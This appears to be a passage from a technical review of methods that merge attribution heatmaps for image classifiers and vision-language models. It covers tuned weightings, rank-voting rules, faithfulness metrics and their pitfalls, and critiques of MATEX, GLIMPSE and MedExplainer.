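Decker and colleagues give method $j$ a weight $\omega_j$ and form the combined heatmap $h_\omega = \sum_j \omega_j h_j$. They choose the weights separately for each prediction. To make the heatmap faithful, they minimise a score called infidelity. A program blurs a random area $R$ that covers 20% of the image and compares the total heatmap score in that area with the resulting fall in the model's output:

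$$\min_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\Big(\sum_{p\in R} h_{\omega,p} - \big(f(x) - f(x \text{ with } R \text{ blurred})\big)\Big)^2\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \omega_j \ge 0,\ \ \sum_j \omega_j = 1.$$

In an invented example, blurring one area of an image lowers the model's output by 0.5, and blurring another lowers it by 0.1. Method A scores the areas 0.6 and 0.3, and method B scores them 0.2 and 0.1.

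| Weight of A | Weight of B | Combined scores | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.44, 0.22 | 0.009 |

The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which do only slightly better than equal weights. Standard software can find such weights exactly, because the combined heatmap is linear in the weights and the score is a squared error. The same procedure works for every score $Q$ of the form $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \gamma_1 h - \gamma_2\rVert^2$, where $\gamma_1$ extracts some quantity from the heatmap and $\gamma_2$ is the value it should have. Decker and colleagues also use it for average sensitivity, which measures how much slight noise in the image changes the heatmap. They tested weights tuned to infidelity, sensitivity and the sum of both.

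Their first theorem is a weighted form of the error identity behind averaging:

$$Q(h_\omega) = \sum_j \omega_j Q(h_j) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \omega_j \lVert \gamma_1(h_j - h_\omega)\rVert^2\Big].$$

As before, the combination never scores worse than the weighted mean of the methods' scores. Rieger and Hansen had to assume an unknown true importance for each pixel, whereas the infidelity version's target $\gamma_2$ is a measured fall in the model's output. Optimal weights also give a stronger guarantee than equal weights. The resulting combination is at least as good as the best single method and the plain average, because putting all the weight on one method and weighting all methods equally are both allowed.

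That guarantee holds for the exact score, but a program can only estimate it from a limited number of blurred areas. The second theorem covers weights $\hat\omega$ estimated from $m$ samples for $J$ methods. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$Q(h_{\hat\omega}) - \min_\omega Q(h_\omega) \le C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16J/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The bound shrinks as $m$ grows, but it is too loose to help with the 50 samples that Decker and colleagues used. For seven methods and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.79. In their proof, $C$ is at least five times the largest squared error that a method can make, so the bound is at least 3.9 times that error. The actual gap can never exceed that error, so the bound rules nothing out with fewer than 770 samples. The evidence for the tuned weights therefore comes from the experiments.

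In the faithfulness experiments, Decker and colleagues combined seven methods, including Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, on ImageNet photographs. They tuned the weights on 50 blurred areas and measured infidelity on 200 new ones. Lower is better:

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Weights tuned to infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
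| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average did worse than the best single method on all five networks, whereas the tuned weights did 7 to 13% better than that method. The tuned weights also gave the lowest infidelity on a set of small everyday photographs and on three sets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples).

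The best weights differed greatly from image to image, and for many methods they covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. This is evidence against any fixed ranking of methods. In a separate experiment with six versions of LIME, the tuned weights were higher for the versions that highlight few areas when the object was small. Finding the weights took about one second per image for infidelity and between 8 and 37 seconds for sensitivity, because for sensitivity every method has to be run on many noisy copies of the image.

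The constraints on the weights also limit which errors tuning can correct. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, each combined score lies between the lowest and highest scores from the methods. In the earlier example of shared error, with scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, no such weights can bring the combined score below 0.7. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness common to all the methods can carry over to the combination, and recommend using a diverse set of methods.

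### Ranking patches and counting votes

Xu and colleagues use each method's scores only to rank the patches of an image, then merge the rankings with a voting rule. The scores don't need to be normalised, because a method's top patch comes first whether its score is 80 or 0.6. But a patch that leads by a wide margin counts the same as one that barely leads.

They compared four voting rules. The Borda count gives each patch points for its position in each method's ranking and adds them up. Reciprocal rank fusion adds $1/(c + r)$ for each method, where $r$ is the patch's position and $c$ is a constant, often 60. Kemeny–Young picks the ranking that reverses the fewest pairwise orderings, counted across all the methods' rankings. The Schulze method also compares patches in pairs, and a patch that beats every other patch by a majority wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains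 of majorities and rates each chain by its weakest majority.

These rules can disagree. Suppose three methods rank three patches in the order A, B, C, and two methods rank them B, C, A. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the three positions, the Borda count is:

| Patch | Points from three methods | Points from two methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 |

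B wins, but A wins under Schulze because it beats both B and C by three methods to two. Kemeny–Young also puts A first, because the order A, B, C contradicts four of the methods' pairwise preferences and B, A, C contradicts five. Under reciprocal rank fusion, B wins if $c$ is 60 and A wins if $c$ is 0.

The right choice of patch depends on why the methods disagree. The majority is probably right about A if the two dissenting methods are merely noisy, but its agreement means little if the three others are variants of one technique with a shared error. Shared error is a real concern in this study because eight of its ten methods send a signal backwards through the network: saliency (the plain gradient), input times gradient, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP. Only occlusion and feature ablation hide parts of the image, so the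 other eight can always outvote them.

The theory behind the voting rules makes two assumptions. One is that the rankings are independent. The other, the noise model, is that a method produces a ranking $r$ with a probability that falls exponentially with its distance $d$ from the true ranking $r^*$:

$$P(r \mid r^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(r, r^*)}.$$

Nobody knows the true ranking, so Xu and colleagues used the merged ranking instead. They then kept only the top $n$ methods, where $n$ was the smallest number for which the distances fitted the exponential curve in a statistical test. They call the votes with this filter "theory" and those without it "naive".

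The study used ImageNet and three medical datasets, which contain blood cells, skin lesions and breast images, with two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The main test masked the 20 highest-ranked patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and measured how well the network still classified the image. A second score, called consistency, is based on how often masking changes the prediction. Lower is better for both. The results for ResNet-18 were:

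| Explanation | ImageNet, performance after masking | ImageNet, consistency | Skin lesions, performance after masking | Skin lesions, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Four votes without filter | 0.35–0.39 | 0.42–0.47 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.58–0.66 |
| Four votes with filter | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.48–0.49 | 0.54–0.57 |

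Voting was often worse than the best single method when the filter wasn't used. With the filter, all four voting rules beat that method on skin lesions and on the main ImageNet test, but none did on ImageNet consistency. Xu and colleagues conclude that a voting rule works only to the extent that the attribution methods fit its noise model.

The filter may have helped simply because it removes weak methods, which can improve even a plain average, as Rieger and Hansen found when they averaged only their two best heatmaps. Xu and colleagues don't report a plain average of the filtered methods, so the effect of the noise model remains unclear. Their test measures how the methods scatter around the ranking merged from them. If most methods overrate the same patch, the merged ranking does too, and the fit can still look good.

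Xu and colleagues found that merging explanations from several models gave about the same results whether the models were trained on separate parts of a dataset or on the same data. Training on separate parts made the models more independent but left the attribution methods unchanged, and methods that explain the same model can still share errors.

### Whether a better score means a better heatmap

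Tuning the weights to lower the infidelity score makes the heatmap more faithful only if that score measures faithfulness. The same condition applies to any other score used to tune the weights.

Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that tuning can go badly wrong. They optimised the insertion score directly by adjusting a mask over the pixels. The resulting heatmaps had the highest insertion scores in the comparison but looked like scattered fragments, and the procedure could even produce the target prediction from an entirely black image. Zhang and McMillan then identified the internal channels that supported the network's answer to the original image, switched them off, and measured insertion again. About 80% of the score remained, so the selected pixels had raised the output largely through parts of the network that the original answer did not depend on.

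Decker and colleagues' procedure has much less room for this, because it chooses only seven weights per image and always produces a mixture of existing heatmaps. But tuning could still favour whichever method suits the score, and scores measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order to two other common scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency tests whether the highlighted part alone preserves the output, and comprehensiveness tests whether deleting that part lowers it. Those two can also conflict with each other. When either border of the heart is enough for the model to answer "yes", a heatmap of the left border alone gets a perfect score for sufficiency but zero for comprehensiveness.

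How a program hides patches also affects the scores. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven heatmap methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. With black patches, the best method had a deletion score of 0.346, hardly better than the 0.355 of a random order. When patches were removed from the attention computation instead, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. The order of the two leading methods, Grad-CAM and a gradient-based version of rollout, depended on how patches were hidden. Weights tuned with black patches on this model would have mostly fitted noise. The model was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking may differ for a more accurate one.

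Decker and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They measured on 200 new areas, which guards against weights that fit only the 50 they were tuned on. They also replaced the blur with other fills. On ResNet18, with a different set of seven methods and zeros as the fill, the tuned weights gave an infidelity of 2.82, compared with 3.14 for the best single method and 3.16 for the average. The improvement does not depend on blurring, although infidelity is still defined the same way.

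Their most informative check uses ROAD, a variant of deletion that fills removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give some reason to trust it. They trained networks to recognise geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that carried no information about the shape, so they could assume that a correct heatmap marks the shape. Average drop, a widely used score that measures the confidence lost when the heatmap masks the image, had the weakest correlation with correctness. In a separate test on ImageNet, a meaningless heatmap with the same value at all but two pixels scored well on average drop but poorly on ROAD.

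On ROAD, the case for tuning to infidelity is weak. The table shows the average change in ResNet18's confidence over nine removal levels, from 10% to 90% of the pixels. Lower is better:

| Heatmap | Average ROAD |
|---|---|
| Weights tuned to sensitivity | −10.37 |
| Weights tuned to both scores | −10.25 |
| VarGrad, the best single method | −9.84 |
| Guided backpropagation | −9.77 |
| Plain average | −9.57 |
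| Weights tuned to infidelity | −9.50 |

The weights tuned to infidelity beat the plain average when up to 40% of the pixels were removed, but did worse than it beyond that. This may be partly because ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, while infidelity also depends on the size of their scores.

The weights tuned to sensitivity did best, although sensitivity doesn't measure faithfulness. A heatmap that never changed would get a perfect sensitivity score. Guided backpropagation was the least sensitive single method on ResNet18 and also did fairly well on ROAD, but Sixt and colleagues found that its heatmaps barely depend on the network's later layers. A method can therefore score fairly well on ROAD even if its heatmaps don't reflect much of the network's computation.

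As a safeguard, Mahlau and Nolde reused their ImageNet settings on traffic signs. The settings transferred to these other images, but both tests used insertion and deletion scores on the same type of network, so the results cannot show that those scores measure faithfulness.

Tuning to several scores at once makes it harder to exploit a flaw in one of them. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine rankings to balance complexity, faithfulness and stability, though someone still has to decide how much each should count. *DeepFaith* (2025) proves that an explanation with certain properties, if it exists, is optimal on ten faithfulness scores at once, including infidelity, insertion and deletion. But the proof takes the effect of hiding each part of the image as fixed, and Poolpol and colleagues found that the choice of what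 replaces the hidden parts can change which method comes first.

### From image classifiers to vision-language models

All three studies tested only classifiers that take images alone as input. Decker and colleagues included transformers such as DeiT and Swin, but these also sort images into a fixed list of categories. No one appears to have published a replication of any of the three studies on vision-language models.

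The results may not carry over to models that generate text. As *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) explains, these models produce one token at a time, and each token depends on both the image and the preceding text. A yes-or-no question still gives a single output to measure, but for a written report, a developer would have to choose which words to explain and might need new weights for each.

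Tuned weights would also fail to show when a model has based its answer only on the wording of the question. A faithful heatmap would then be blank, but Decker and colleagues scale every heatmap so that its highest score is 1, and their weights add up to 1, so the combination always highlights something.

*Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), the closest multimodal work, combines two heatmaps from CLIP using a fixed rule, without tuning or voting. One heatmap changes with the question but can miss other relevant objects, and the other separates objects from the background but hardly responds to the question. The rule keeps a patch bright if either heatmap highlights it.

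## Fusing attention, gradients and text in vision-language models

Some designs for vision-language models combine several signals from inside one model instead of averaging the finished heatmaps of separate methods. *MATEX* (Imran, Lee and Lee, 2026) does this for chest X-rays by merging gradients, attention and the anatomical words in a radiologist's report. Three other designs combine heatmaps across the words of an answer, across image resolutions, or across many masked copies of an image.

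### How MATEX builds a heatmap

The user gives MATEX an X-ray and a phrase such as "local consolidation in the left mid lung". Consolidation means that fluid or other material has replaced the air in part of the lung. CLIP converts the image and the phrase into vectors, and the heatmap should explain their matching score $S$, which is the similarity between the two vectors.

Imran and colleagues used CLIP's pretrained ViT-B/32 image encoder, which has 12 layers and cuts the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. At CLIP's usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives only a 7 by 7 grid of patches. They report no results for medical models such as BioViL, which was trained on chest X-rays.

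The first component is a gradient heatmap, $A_{\text{grad}}$. MATEX weights attention by the length of the value vectors, because a large attention weight on a very short value vector carries little information. It then brings in the gradient of $S$ with respect to those vectors, taken from the last two or three layers. Imran and colleagues show this step in a diagram but give no formula for it.

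The second ingredient, $A_{\text{flow}}$, uses attention from all $L$ layers. For each patch, MATEX takes the attention $A^{(l)}$ that CLIP's summary token pays to it in layer $l$ and computes a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{flow}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l A^{(l)}, \qquad w_l = \frac{e^{\tau l}}{\sum_{k} e^{\tau k}}.$$

A positive $\tau$ gives later layers more weight. With $\tau = 0.2$, for example, the last of 12 layers gets about 20% of the weight and the first about 2%. Imran and colleagues call this step rollout, but Abnar and Zuidema's rollout multiplies the layers' matrices to follow information that passes from patch to patch. A weighted sum does not track these indirect routes.

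A third component lowers the score of patches on which the layers disagree. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of patch $i$'s attention across the layers, its consistency is

$$C_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_i}.$$

The formula has little effect on typical attention weights. The weights of one token add up to 1, so with 49 patches and a summary token they average 0.02. A patch with a weight of 0.02 in half the layers and 0.10 in the other half has a standard deviation of 0.04 and a consistency of 0.96. A patch that every layer ignores has a consistency of 1. The filter therefore reduces the first patch's value by 4% and leaves the second's unchanged, although the model attended more to the first. Because attention weights lie between 0 and 1, $C_i$ is never below two thirds.

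MATEX also scores the words of the phrase using attention and gradients from CLIP's text encoder, producing a second map that shows which words mattered for the match. The text affects the image heatmap through the gradient of $S$ and through a separate rule-based program that looks for anatomical terms, but the word scores are not part of the heatmap's formula.

This program links each term to a rectangle in the image. For "left base", the rectangle runs from 0 to 0.5 across the image and from 0.6 to 1 down it. Let $u$ and $v$ be a patch's position within the rectangle, each running from 0 at one edge to 1 at the opposite edge. For one rectangle, the position map is

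$$M = 1 + (\lambda_s - 1)\cdot 16\,u(1-u)\,v(1-v)$$

inside it and 1 everywhere else. The factor 16 scales the product so that $M$ reaches $\lambda_s$ at the centre. Imran and colleagues describe these as Gaussian maps, but their formula gives a parabola in each direction that falls to its minimum at the edge. If the phrase contains no anatomical term, $M$ is 1 everywhere and has no effect.

The two rectangles printed as examples appear to have left and right reversed. On a standard frontal chest X-ray, the patient's right lung is on the left side of the image, but Imran and colleagues place "right apex" between 0.5 and 1 of the image's width. If the coordinate runs from left to right, as is usual, this raises the scores of the wrong lung. They describe their example heatmaps as closely aligned with the findings, so their software may use different ranges from the printed ones.

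The last step adds everything up, where $\odot$ means multiplication patch by patch:

$$A_{\text{MATEX}} = 0.5A_{\text{grad}} + 0.2A_{\text{flow}} + \gamma\,(C \odot A_{\text{grad}}) + 0.2\,(M \odot A_{\text{grad}}).$$

The weight $\gamma$ is typically 0.3 or 0.4, and users can change the other weights too. Collecting the terms gives

$$A_{\text{MATEX}} = A_{\text{grad}} \odot (0.5 + \gamma C + 0.2M) + 0.2A_{\text{flow}}.$$

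Three of the four terms are rescaled copies of one gradient heatmap, so any error in that heatmap enters all three. Only $A_{\text{flow}}$ could offset the error, but its influence depends on its scale. The formula does not specify how to bring gradients and attention to a common scale, and without one the larger values dominate, as in a plain average.

### What a built-in position map can do

Imran and colleagues illustrate the position map with a report that mentions an opacity in the left lower lung. The model's own heatmap highlights the mediastinum, the area between the lungs, and the position map shifts the heatmap towards the lower lung, which they regard as the correct place. If the model used the mediastinum, the shift makes the heatmap more plausible but less faithful, and hides a fault that a radiologist would want to know about.

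The size of the effect depends on how a design combines the two maps. Suppose the model's own signal puts 10% of its mass in the marked region, and a position map puts 60% there. An equal mix puts

$$0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 35\%$$

in the region, although nothing about the model has changed. If the region covers 10% of the image, the model's own signal does no better than an even map, but the mix appears to do 3.5 times better than chance.

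MATEX multiplies its position map with the gradient heatmap instead of adding it, which limits the effect. The highest value of $\lambda_s$ that Imran and colleagues tried was 3.5. With $\gamma = 0.3$ and $C$ close to 1, the bracket in the fusion formula is then 1.0 outside the rectangle and 1.5 at its centre. The table assumes that the whole marked region gets the full increase and the rest of the image gets none, and leaves out $A_{\text{flow}}$:

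| Model's own signal in the marked region | Equal mix with the position map | MATEX, strongest setting | $M \odot A_{\text{grad}}$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 35% | 14% | 28% |
| 30% | 45% | 39% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 84% |

Multiplication cannot create a signal where the gradient heatmap has none, but the equal mix puts 30% of the mass in a region the model ignored. The last column shows the result of using only the position term. Imran and colleagues suggest giving this term more weight to make explanations follow anatomy more closely, which moves the result from the third column towards the fourth.

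A rise from 10% to 14% can still change a score that depends on how the patches are ranked. If a patch outside the rectangle scores 0.10 and one at its centre scores 0.07, the position map raises the centre patch to 0.105, which puts it first.

Several controls would show how much of a heatmap comes from the position map:

- Replace the model's weights with random numbers, as Sixt and colleagues did with image classifiers. If the heatmap still falls on the marked regions, the model did not put it there.
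- Score the position map by itself, without any input from the model. An average of the places where radiologists usually mark a finding would make a similar baseline.
- Set $\lambda_s$ to 1, which switches the map off, and compare the scores.
- Give the program "right" where the phrase has "left", while CLIP still receives the original phrase. Any movement of the heatmap then comes from the position map alone.

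Imran and colleagues report none of these controls. They also report no ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, so their results cannot show which parts of MATEX help.

### Results for MATEX

The data came from MS-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays that pairs phrases from radiology reports with boxes around the findings they describe. A phrase that mentions the left mid lung also indicates where the box is, so the input to MATEX's program contains part of the answer that an overlap score would check. Imran and colleagues define such a score but report no values for it. They base their claim of better alignment with radiologists' markings on five example images.

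The measured results come from hiding parts of the image or the text. The strongest competitor was M2IB, a method that adds noise to the model's internal features and highlights those that it must leave intact to keep the image matched to the text. The results for the image were:

| Method | Confidence drop (lower is better) | Confidence increase (higher is better) | ROAR+ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
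| Grad-CAM | 2.76 | 12.64 | 3.54 |
| RISE | 3.94 | 7.28 | 16.79 |
| Plain gradient | 0.81 | 35.08 | 25.46 |
| M2IB | 0.55 | 45.92 | 38.70 |
| MATEX | 0.51 | 47.55 | 37.90 |

MATEX and M2IB are nearly tied. MATEX leads by 0.04 on confidence drop, with a reported uncertainty of 0.03, and by 1.63 on confidence increase, with an uncertainty of 1.10. M2IB leads by 0.8 on ROAR+, which retrains the model after masking the top-ranked areas. For the words of the phrase, MATEX has the best ROAR+ score (16.98, against 16.31 for M2IB), while RISE does better on the other two scores.

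Imran and colleagues also define confidence drop in a way that contradicts how they interpret it. They describe it as the confidence lost after masking the highlighted pixels and count a low value as good, but hiding the pixels that matter should lower confidence a lot. A low value is good only if the test keeps the highlighted pixels and hides the rest, as the common average drop score does. If that is what they computed, the result deserves little weight, because average drop had the weakest correlation with correctness in Domeniconi and colleagues' experiments.

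One advantage of these scores over overlap with a box is that they come from running the model on altered inputs, so a position map improves them only if it points to areas that matter to CLIP. MATEX may well have found such areas, but the plain gradient already scores well on all three measures, and without an ablation we can't tell how much the position map contributes. MATEX takes about 40% more computing time because it sends gradients back through several layers. Imran and colleagues also acknowledge that its results are sensitive to the settings, which they tuned on a validation set, but they don't say which score they optimized.

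### Adding up heatmaps over a generated answer

For models that write whole sentences, Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, computes a heatmap for each token of the answer and adds the heatmaps up.

For one answer token $t$, GLIMPSE multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and keeps the positive results. It gives more weight to attention heads that concentrate on positions with large positive gradients. It then propagates the scores through the layers, giving more weight to layers with large gradients and to later layers. The final score $R(t,i)$ measures how relevant input token $i$ was to answer token $t$.

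The sum gives each answer token a weight $\beta_t$. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gave to the token, and $a_t$ the token's average relevance score for the words of the question. The combined score of image patch $i$ is

$$H_i = \sum_t \beta_t R(t,i), \qquad \beta_t = \frac{p_t\,a_t}{\sum_k p_k\,a_k}.$$

In an invented example, the answer mentions rice, a spoon and noodles. Their probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and their relevance scores for the question are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Rice then gets about 65% of the weight, the spoon 29% and the noodles 5%.

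Shen describes a similar case with a photograph of several dishes. The model's answer included noodles that were not in the picture, and the heatmap for that word highlighted an area with nothing resembling noodles. Because the model had low confidence in the word, its heatmap contributed little to the combined heatmap. Shen counts this as an advantage. It makes the combined heatmap cleaner, but it also hides the area highlighted for "noodles", which someone investigating the error would need to see and can still find in the separate heatmap for that word. Low confidence does not reduce the contribution of a false word that the model produces with high confidence.

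Shen tested GLIMPSE on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, with questions from VQA-HAT. That dataset's human attention maps record which parts of blurred photographs people sharpened to answer a question. The scores include rank correlation with these maps and NSS, which measures how many standard deviations the heatmap is above its own average at the places people attended to most.

Shen also ran deletion and insertion tests on the model's confidence in its original answer. The table gives the results for the first 30% of patches. TMME is an earlier method by Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf that also multiplies attention by gradients.

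| Heatmap | NSS | Rank correlation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human attention | – | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

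GLIMPSE did best of the attribution methods on all four scores. However, the human maps beat it on deletion and insertion, although they contain no information about the model. For these everyday photographs, the areas people needed also predicted well what would change the model's answer. This gives some support to using marked regions as a reference. It also means that a heatmap can score well just by marking the objects the question asks about, much as the edge detector did in *IROF*.

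Shen evaluated the ablations only on the two comparisons with human attention. Removing the preference for later layers lowered NSS from 1.014 to −0.210, by far the largest effect. Ignoring the model's confidence in each word lowered it to 0.798, and ignoring the link to the question lowered it to 0.899. Shen reports the settings that scored best, which favours heatmaps that look right to people and may make the comparisons somewhat optimistic.

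An earlier study used a perturbation-based method on the same dataset, found a rank correlation of −0.20, and concluded that vision-language models attend to different parts of an image than people do. Shen argues that the correlation of 0.25 points to a fault in the earlier method rather than in the models. The two studies used different models and perhaps different questions, as Shen notes, so the comparison is loose. If researchers choose a method because its heatmaps match where people look, that match can't count as evidence that the models attend to the same places.

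Shen also gives examples in which disagreement with people did not mean the explanation was bad. When asked about the type of a tennis court, people looked at the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered that it was a clay court.

### Combining image resolutions

Instead of using gradients, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions*, built on a technique called the logit lens. To choose the next word, a language model multiplies the vector of the current text token by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector $z_i$ of an image patch:

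$$a_i = [W_U z_i]_k,$$

where $k$ is the word to explain. If the vector of a patch gives "dog" a high score, the patch lights up in the heatmap for "dog".

This score shows that information about dogs is present at the patch's position, but not whether the answer depended on it. Liang and colleagues read the patch vectors after the last layer, but at that point the model uses only the current text token's vector to choose its next word. They therefore go too far in treating the score as the patch's influence on the word.

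Their first addition runs the model on the picture at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size, then scales the three heatmaps back and averages them. At half size, each patch covers an area twice as wide and twice as high in the original, so one patch may contain a whole object instead of a fragment. For models that accept only one input size, the method places the smaller picture on a blank background. Adding a fourth size of 125% gave the best results, while using only sizes of 100% or more did worse than the default range.

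The second addition removes traces of earlier words. The vector for the current word also carries information about the words before it, which can leave a glow over unrelated parts of the image. For each earlier token, Liang and colleagues compare the 50 words that the model considered most likely at that point with the 50 most likely words now. If the two rankings differ, they treat the earlier token as unrelated and give its heatmap a large weight in an average $\hat A$. They then subtract this average from the current heatmap $A$ and keep only positive values:

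$$\tilde A = \max(A - \beta\hat A,\ 0).$$

The factor $\beta$ makes $\beta\hat A$ match $A$ as closely as possible. For example, if two patches score 0.8 and 0.4 in the current heatmap and 0.4 each in the average, $\beta$ is 1.5. The subtraction leaves 0.2 for the first patch and nothing for the second. Subtracting removes scores spread evenly across the image, but it can also remove real evidence if an earlier word refers to the same object.

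The current version has a new title, *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, and new names for both steps. Liang and colleagues originally justified the first step by arguing that a patch's vector contains too little context. They now accept that these vectors already carry information from the whole image, and present the change of size as a way to depend less on one fixed grid. They also now call overlap with object outlines a measure of plausibility rather than a sign of faithfulness. To test whether the highlighted areas affect the model's output, they added deletion and insertion tests that keep the preceding words fixed. They cite earlier work on tests with random weights but report no such test themselves.

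### A scoring trap

Liang and colleagues use two scores that illustrate how a nearly blank heatmap can score well. Obj-IoU measures the overlap between the heatmap for an object word and the outline of that object. Func-IoU applies to punctuation and other tokens without visual content. Heatmaps for these tokens should be dark, so darker ones score higher.

The results for a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on captions for the COCO collection of everyday photographs include a version of rollout that uses gradients, called Grad-Rollout. TAM is an earlier method based on the logit lens that also subtracts the traces of preceding words. The last column is not part of the published results and shows what a plain average of the two scores would give:

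| Method | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 | 36.6 |
| Grad-Rollout | 1.27 | 99.51 | 2.51 | 50.4 |
| TAM | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 | 47.9 |
| Liang and colleagues | 29.35 | 91.57 | 44.45 | 60.5 |

Grad-Rollout scores 99.51 out of 100 on Func-IoU, which measures how dark the heatmaps of function words stay, but only 1.27 for covering the object, probably because its heatmaps are dark almost everywhere. It would look like the best method in the table on Func-IoU alone, and it would rank ahead of TAM on a plain average of the two scores.

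F1-IoU avoids this because it is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low:

$$\text{F1-IoU} = \frac{2 \times 1.27 \times 99.51}{1.27 + 99.51} = 2.51.$$

It does not remove the problem entirely. The full method beats TAM by 5.35 points on F1-IoU. If it had kept TAM's Obj-IoU and improved only Func-IoU, F1-IoU would still have risen from 39.10 to 42.14, so more than half of the gain would have come without better object coverage. Object coverage improved much more on a larger model, InternVL2.5-8B, from 19.98 to 32.16.

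In the ablation on Qwen2-VL-2B, the second addition alone gave an Obj-IoU of 27.07 and an F1-IoU of 41.78. Averaging over three image sizes raised these to 29.35 and 44.45. The heatmaps therefore fit the objects slightly better, which is a gain in plausibility.

### Combining masked images without gradients

Researchers can't access a model's gradients and internal vectors if a company offers the model only as an online service. *MedExplainer* (Xu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's replies. The team, which is not the one that tested voting rules, tried the method on Medical-Gemma-4B, whose weights are public, and on Google's Gemini.

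The method divides a medical image into 100 to 150 regions of similar pixels and makes 1,000 copies, each with 30% of the regions hidden. For each copy, it prompts the model for the probability, to two decimals, that the image matches a description of a disease. It then trains fifty decision trees to predict these probabilities from which regions were visible. Each tree repeatedly splits the copies by whether a particular region is visible, such as region 12. A region scores high if splitting on it separates high probabilities from low ones.

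This is close to RISE, with trees instead of a simple average. But the heatmap explains a number the model wrote when asked to act as a classifier, which may differ from the probability the model assigns internally. The description comes from the Wikipedia article on the patient's true disease, so the heatmap shows what supports the correct diagnosis, even if the model would have given a different one.

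Xu and colleagues open with a case in which a model correctly identified a bladder tumour, but the heatmap highlighted a normal bulge nearby. They conclude that the explanation method failed. As in the example of the hospital label, the model's correct answer does not prove this. Determining whether the method failed would require an occlusion test of the tumour and the bulge.

On CT scans of patients with COVID-19, the method's heatmaps had an IoU of 0.72 with the infected areas that experts had outlined. The best competitor, a perturbation method called RealEXP, reached 0.64, LIME 0.44 and Grad-CAM 0.36. These differences are large, but they measure plausibility, not faithfulness. For faithfulness, Xu and colleagues report how well the trees reproduce the model's replies. On the ROCO collection of radiology images, the trees accounted for 93% of the variation in the replies, after an adjustment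 for the number of trees. They define this score on the same masked copies the trees learned from, so it may overstate how well the trees would predict replies to new copies.

The MedExplainer paper also stresses stability, meaning that repeated runs select the same regions. MedExplainer scored 0.96 out of 1 on ROCO, compared with 0.68 for LIME. Stability matters to a doctor who needs the same explanation twice, but like low sensitivity, it does not show that a heatmap is faithful. On breast ultrasound images, the paper reports a stability of 0.95 in the main comparison but 0.85 in the ablation, for what should be the same configuration.

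Two parts of the published design cannot work as described. One is a weight that should give more influence to copies that resemble the original image. With $s$ as the share of regions left visible and $\lambda = 0.3$, the weight is

$$e^{\lambda(1-s)} = e^{0.3 \times 0.3} \approx 1.09$$

for every copy, because every copy hides 30% of its regions. Multiplying all of them by the same number does not change how a tree splits them. Yet in the ablation on ROCO, adding this weight raised stability from 0.76 to 0.96. Something else must have differed between the two runs, or the software differs from the formula.

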